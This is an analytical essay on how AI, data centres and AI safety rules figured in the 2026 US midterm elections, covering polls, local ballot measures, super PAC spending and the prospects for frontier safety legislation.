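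The election could show whether worry about jobs turns into support for AI safety rules outside surveys. But much of the debate has been about data centres (the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models) and their effect on electricity bills.

### Two majorities in one poll

The AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to both questions.

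Two majorities this large will overlap whatever the cause, so the overlap doesn't show that one worry leads to the other, though campaigners could easily read it that way. If 80 people in 100 want workers protected and 80 want AI under human control, at least 60 must want both. If the two views were unrelated, we would expect 64 to want both, and support for human control would be 80% both among people who wanted workers protected and among those who didn't.

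If the two worries were linked, those groups would differ, but the headline percentages don't show whether they do. Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that fear for jobs came first. Distrust of technology companies could cause both worries, or fear of losing control of AI could lead people to worry about their jobs.

Respondents could also call every goal important without having to choose between them. Most wanted the government to limit environmental harm and grow the economy too, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

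Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver in that article, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which are narrow systems. He then brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to exterminate humanity. Theusch may not separate the two dangers as a legislator would, and a law on frontier models would not affect self-driving trucks. He also said he could do nothing to control where AI goes, which is not the same as demanding a law.

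Neither party had a clear advantage on AI. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

### Votes on data centres

The clearest results came from 41 local ballot measures, most of which proposed bans, temporary halts or tighter planning rules for data centres. Opponents won 39 of them according to *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) and 40 according to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating conditions on large data centre companies that seek tax breaks.

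PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who strongly opposed data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. Gina Hinojosa, who won in Texas, had promised an immediate halt to new data centres.

The local results overstate how strongly the country as a whole opposes data centres, since some towns were voting on a project nearby. But a Gallup survey in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

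A ban on data centres protects few jobs directly and doesn't require anyone to test a model. Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, expects AI companies to respond by building in other states or countries. Still, local bans could slow frontier AI if enough places adopt them. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term halts could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Anger about electricity bills might therefore delay frontier model training more than a reporting law would.

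### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

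Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The main exception was the competitive race in South Carolina, where two linked groups spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

Party seems to have mattered more than a candidate's backers in this apparent defeat for the industry, since most of the Republicans whom Public First supported in close races lost too. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that supports rules on AI and data centres, won all six races it spent money on. The group's spending may not explain these wins, because if each candidate had an 80% chance of winning without it, all six would still win about a quarter of the time.

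The two big networks' television and digital advertisements also largely avoided AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). The networks' results are therefore better evidence of the power of money than of what voters think of AI rules.

A Democratic primary in New York in June is more informative, because a swing between the parties can't affect it. The industry's network, Leading the Future, spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supports frontier safety regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a halt to building data centres. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for frontier safety rules, points out that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future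 got involved, so the attacks may even have helped him.

### How many votes did AI move?

Poll results differed widely, mostly because pollsters asked different questions. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll, and Reason cites an NBC News poll. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,502 registered voters for an organisation that Bores launched after his defeat. Hiscott and Hendrycks give the highest figure, from a poll of midterm voters.

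| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue in deciding your vote, in your own words | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% said AI data centres |
| Bores's organisation, September | How much voters care about 13 issues | AI came last |
| Midterm voters, November | Crucial or major factors in your vote for Congress | 56% included AI and data centres |

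These results can all be true because a voter can have many major factors but only one most important issue. More people cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than cited AI.

Strong feelings about data centres didn't necessarily change votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) finds that most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one in their area, and they still voted mainly for Republicans.

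Several figures that circulated after the election are weaker evidence than they seem. Newsweek had scored every member of Congress on AI policy, and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next day were AI "boosters". This result is hard to interpret without knowing how many House Republicans were boosters overall. If 80% were, we would expect 12 of any 15 losers to be boosters even if AI made no difference. A better test would compare boosters and sceptics in similar districts.

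Democrats led by 21 points on data centres among battleground voters in a poll released by the campaign group Climate Power, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). But people who have already decided to vote for a party tend to prefer it on most subjects.

Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Candidates in hard races were especially likely to use this message, so their results don't show that it failed. Tech Oversight found messages about the technology industry in 86% of toss-up Senate races and every toss-up race for governor. Reason suggests another explanation for the weaker results, that Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats with less to attack.

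*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI did not decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. The polls support this. AI probably added to Democratic margins in some places, but nobody has separated that effect from voters' other complaints about the government.

### Electricity, children and safety scares

Electricity bills are the best explanation for the ballot measures. According to Reason, higher electricity prices are voters' main worry about data centres. Candidates such as Mary Peltola, running for the Senate in Alaska, blamed data centres for rising bills. According to Fortune (2025), the issue had already helped Democrats win in Virginia and New Jersey in November 2025. Fortune treated fear of job losses as a separate source of the backlash. People who mainly want cheaper electricity might be satisfied if technology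 companies paid for their own power, even without limits on what models can do.

Parents' worries about chatbots also create demand for AI regulation. Tech Oversight found that protecting children was one of the themes in campaign advertisements, though its searches also picked up messages about social media. Free Systems' May 2026 essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* examined three years of state AI bills and found that they concentrated on specific, near-term problems, especially child safety and schools. Such rules would apply to a small companion chatbot as much as to a frontier model.

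**Safety incidents and warnings** are the most direct alternative to jobs as an explanation for why people want AI under human control. In May 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reported that the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had quickly made AI safety and cybersecurity more visible in Washington. By the time AP-NORC published its poll, leaders of frontier AI companies had called for a slowdown. People could have heard those warnings and wanted human control without thinking about their jobs.

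Timing alone can't show whether the incidents changed public opinion. Half of the registered voters in Gold's September poll thought AI was moving too fast, and AP-NORC found that 64% of all adults thought so later that month. Because the polls covered different populations and may have worded the question differently, the gap isn't evidence that alarm rose by 14 points in two weeks. Pollsters would need to have asked the same question before and after each incident to measure a change.

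The general swing to the Democrats explains the election results much better than it explains public demand for AI rules. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats. Newton lists high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption as the main complaints in exit polls. But over half of Republicans also think AI is developing too fast, so the demand for rules does not come only from people who dislike the president.

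The most common themes in the advertisements Tech Oversight studied were living costs and corruption. The study's introduction also mentions data centre pauses, children, AI's dangers and AI systems that deny people health coverage, but not job loss. However, the group searched for terms such as "data center", "big tech" and "kids online", so it could have missed an advertisement about AI layoffs that used none of them. Its results therefore can't be used to measure how often candidates campaigned on jobs.

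At least one prominent candidate campaigned on both jobs and AI safety. Curi reports that Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, called AI the most important issue of the election and tied it to jobs and affordability. El-Sayed also wanted a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A platform like this could lead worried workers to support frontier safety regulation, but one campaign isn't enough to tell whether it did.

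### Could job politics crowd out safety?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, expects jobs to become a much more prominent issue and thinks this could be bad for safety policy. *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, which Leicht wrote soon after OpenAI released its report-writing agent Deep Research, argues that people notice when they or their friends lose work and vote on it, and that politicians have long experience of promising to protect jobs. Once AI becomes a jobs issue, a proposal to test models for dangerous abilities would have to compete with job losses for headlines and time in Congress.

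Leicht gives the early example of Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project. When OpenAI and its partners announced it, executives predicted enormous changes to science and the economy, and reporters repeatedly asked about jobs.

The midterms partly support this argument. A familiar, concrete complaint dominated the discussion of AI, though it was the cost of living, not unemployment. Yet safety policy does not seem to have suffered. Hashim thinks the result made strong legislation on frontier models much more likely, partly because Democrats need fewer compromises and partly because members of Congress have less reason to fear the industry's money. This suggests that an issue voters care about can help a less popular one by changing who holds power.

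Job losses might still have a different effect once they are larger. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Leicht said that politicians would probably stay fairly quiet about AI until after the midterms and then feel compelled to act in 2027. Candidates have talked about AI more than Leicht predicted. Leicht also argued that a small, concentrated loss, such as 20,000 people losing work in a single industry or company, would be enough to make jobs a national issue.

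Free Systems sets a much higher bar, predicting a real backlash only if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public blames AI. In a labour force of about 170 million, a two-point rise would mean about 3.4 million more people out of work. The essay relies on estimates that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. It describes the two-point figure as speculative, and the estimates come mostly from periods when jobs and economic growth fell together.

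By October 2026, companies had attributed more than 200,000 layoffs to AI, but AI was still not a leading issue for most voters. This is evidence against the idea that any visible job loss will set off a backlash. But those layoffs were spread over three and a half years and many employers, so they don't show how voters would react if one well-known profession collapsed in a few months.

### Three strategies for safety advocates

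Leicht describes three ways that safety advocates could respond to job politics, each with a serious risk.

| Strategy | Possible gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ally with threatened workers | Popular support, especially for slowing AI development | Officials who favour technology stop listening |
| Ally with AI's builders | Influence while pro-technology politicians hold power | A backlash against AI also hits safety policy |
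| Stay apart from both | Access to politicians on all sides | Nobody cares enough to pass costly rules |

Safety groups also find it hard to stay neutral. If one openly joins a party or a union campaign, politicians on the other side may stop believing that the rest are neutral.

The midterms made an alliance with the industry look riskier, since voters punished some of its allies and Democrats now control Congress. Real groups don't fit neatly into one row of the table. Public First takes money from an AI developer, supports candidates in both parties and campaigns for stronger safeguards, so it is trying to get some of the benefits of all three approaches.

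In a later essay, *AI & Jobs*, Leicht warns that politicians want to do something about job losses but have no good policy to adopt. Leicht thinks that a universal basic income is unpopular and does little for people's sense of purpose or political power, and that barriers to adopting AI may just make an economy less competitive. If safety groups and AI companies can't offer better ideas, politicians may stop asking them for advice and copy old ideas, such as the limits on automation in the dockworkers' contract.

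In the same essay, however, Leicht gives safety groups a reason to get involved. Leicht calls job disruption uniquely suited to bringing AI policy into mainstream politics because voters already understand it, whereas loss of control has no comparable precedent.

### The case for a joint campaign

Some campaigners are already combining the issues. In *Statement*, Kleinman (2026) responded to the election for the Future of Life Institute, which works to prevent extreme risks from AI. Kleinman accuses AI companies of peddling "companions for children, replacement for workers" and forcing data centres on communities that don't want them, and treats the results as a demand for strong guardrails and accountability. Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, similarly presents the election as a victory for people united against data centres, AI and powerful technology executives.

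The argument for such a coalition is that its members have the same opponents and different strengths. Unions can bring members and money, local groups can win votes on data centres, and safety organisations know how frontier models work and what a law on them should require. The groups don't need to share the same main fear, as long as they can agree on what to ask for.

In practice, one partner can get what it wants while the other loses. Leicht's example of cooperation is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the risks of the largest models. Safety advocates sought help from SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, which supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, less than two weeks after signing two other bills that protect performers from unauthorised AI copies of themselves. This shows how easily a politician can approve the actors' bills and reject the safety bill,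 though one case can't show that the first crowded out the second.

Workers also disagree among themselves. An electricians' union whose members build data centres has good reason to oppose the building bans that others in the coalition want. Slower AI development might help call-centre workers while electricians lose contracts.

Newton, who discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, thinks AI politics could go the same way as Congress's efforts against social media companies. After 2018, Congress spent about four years attacking those companies, but it treated privacy, bullying, propaganda and children's safety as one subject and never agreed on a goal. It still has not passed a comprehensive privacy law. In Newton's view, voters have now given Democrats a mandate against data centres, billionaires' money and threats to their jobs and lives, without settling what should replace the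 status quo. A broad coalition would have more supporters, but it could easily repeat Congress's mistake.

A coalition would therefore do better with a few shared demands than with a long list of complaints. One promising demand is access to AI companies' data. Leicht told ChinaTalk that developers have the best records of whether customers use models to assist workers or to take over whole tasks, and that governments should find a way to use those records. Safety inspectors and labour officials need different information, but both need a legal right to get it from the same companies.

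### Plans for the new Congress

The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, so most post-election proposals are still plans. The most detailed comes from Lori Trahan, one of the two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) promises an updated version of the bill that would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and make developers report near misses. It would also let the government order specific fixes or pause a model when a developer fails to reduce a catastrophic risk.

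These changes strengthen frontier safety regulation but do not protect anyone from being replaced by a model. Trahan writes in the essay that people want to know whether their jobs will exist in five years and expect Congress to do more than prevent a disaster. But Trahan calls for action on catastrophic risk "most immediately", and so appears to want safety duties first, whatever Congress later does for workers.

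Hashim expects a law stronger than the original FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, with compulsory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Hashim also thinks new kinds of law are possible, such as strict liability for developers or a halt to data centres. The forecast does not include worker protection.

Adding job protections to a frontier safety bill could help or hurt its chances of passing. If Democrats end up with 56 senators, as Hashim thought possible the morning after the vote, they will need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump would still have to sign the bill. Republican voters want workers protected about as much as Democratic voters do, but the two parties' politicians favour different methods. Free Systems found that Democratic state bills mostly limit how employers monitor workers or use AI to make decisions about them,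 while Republican bills tend to provide for data collection, reports on job effects and training plans. A duty to report AI's effects on employment would probably be easier to attach to a frontier safety bill than a limit on replacing workers with AI.
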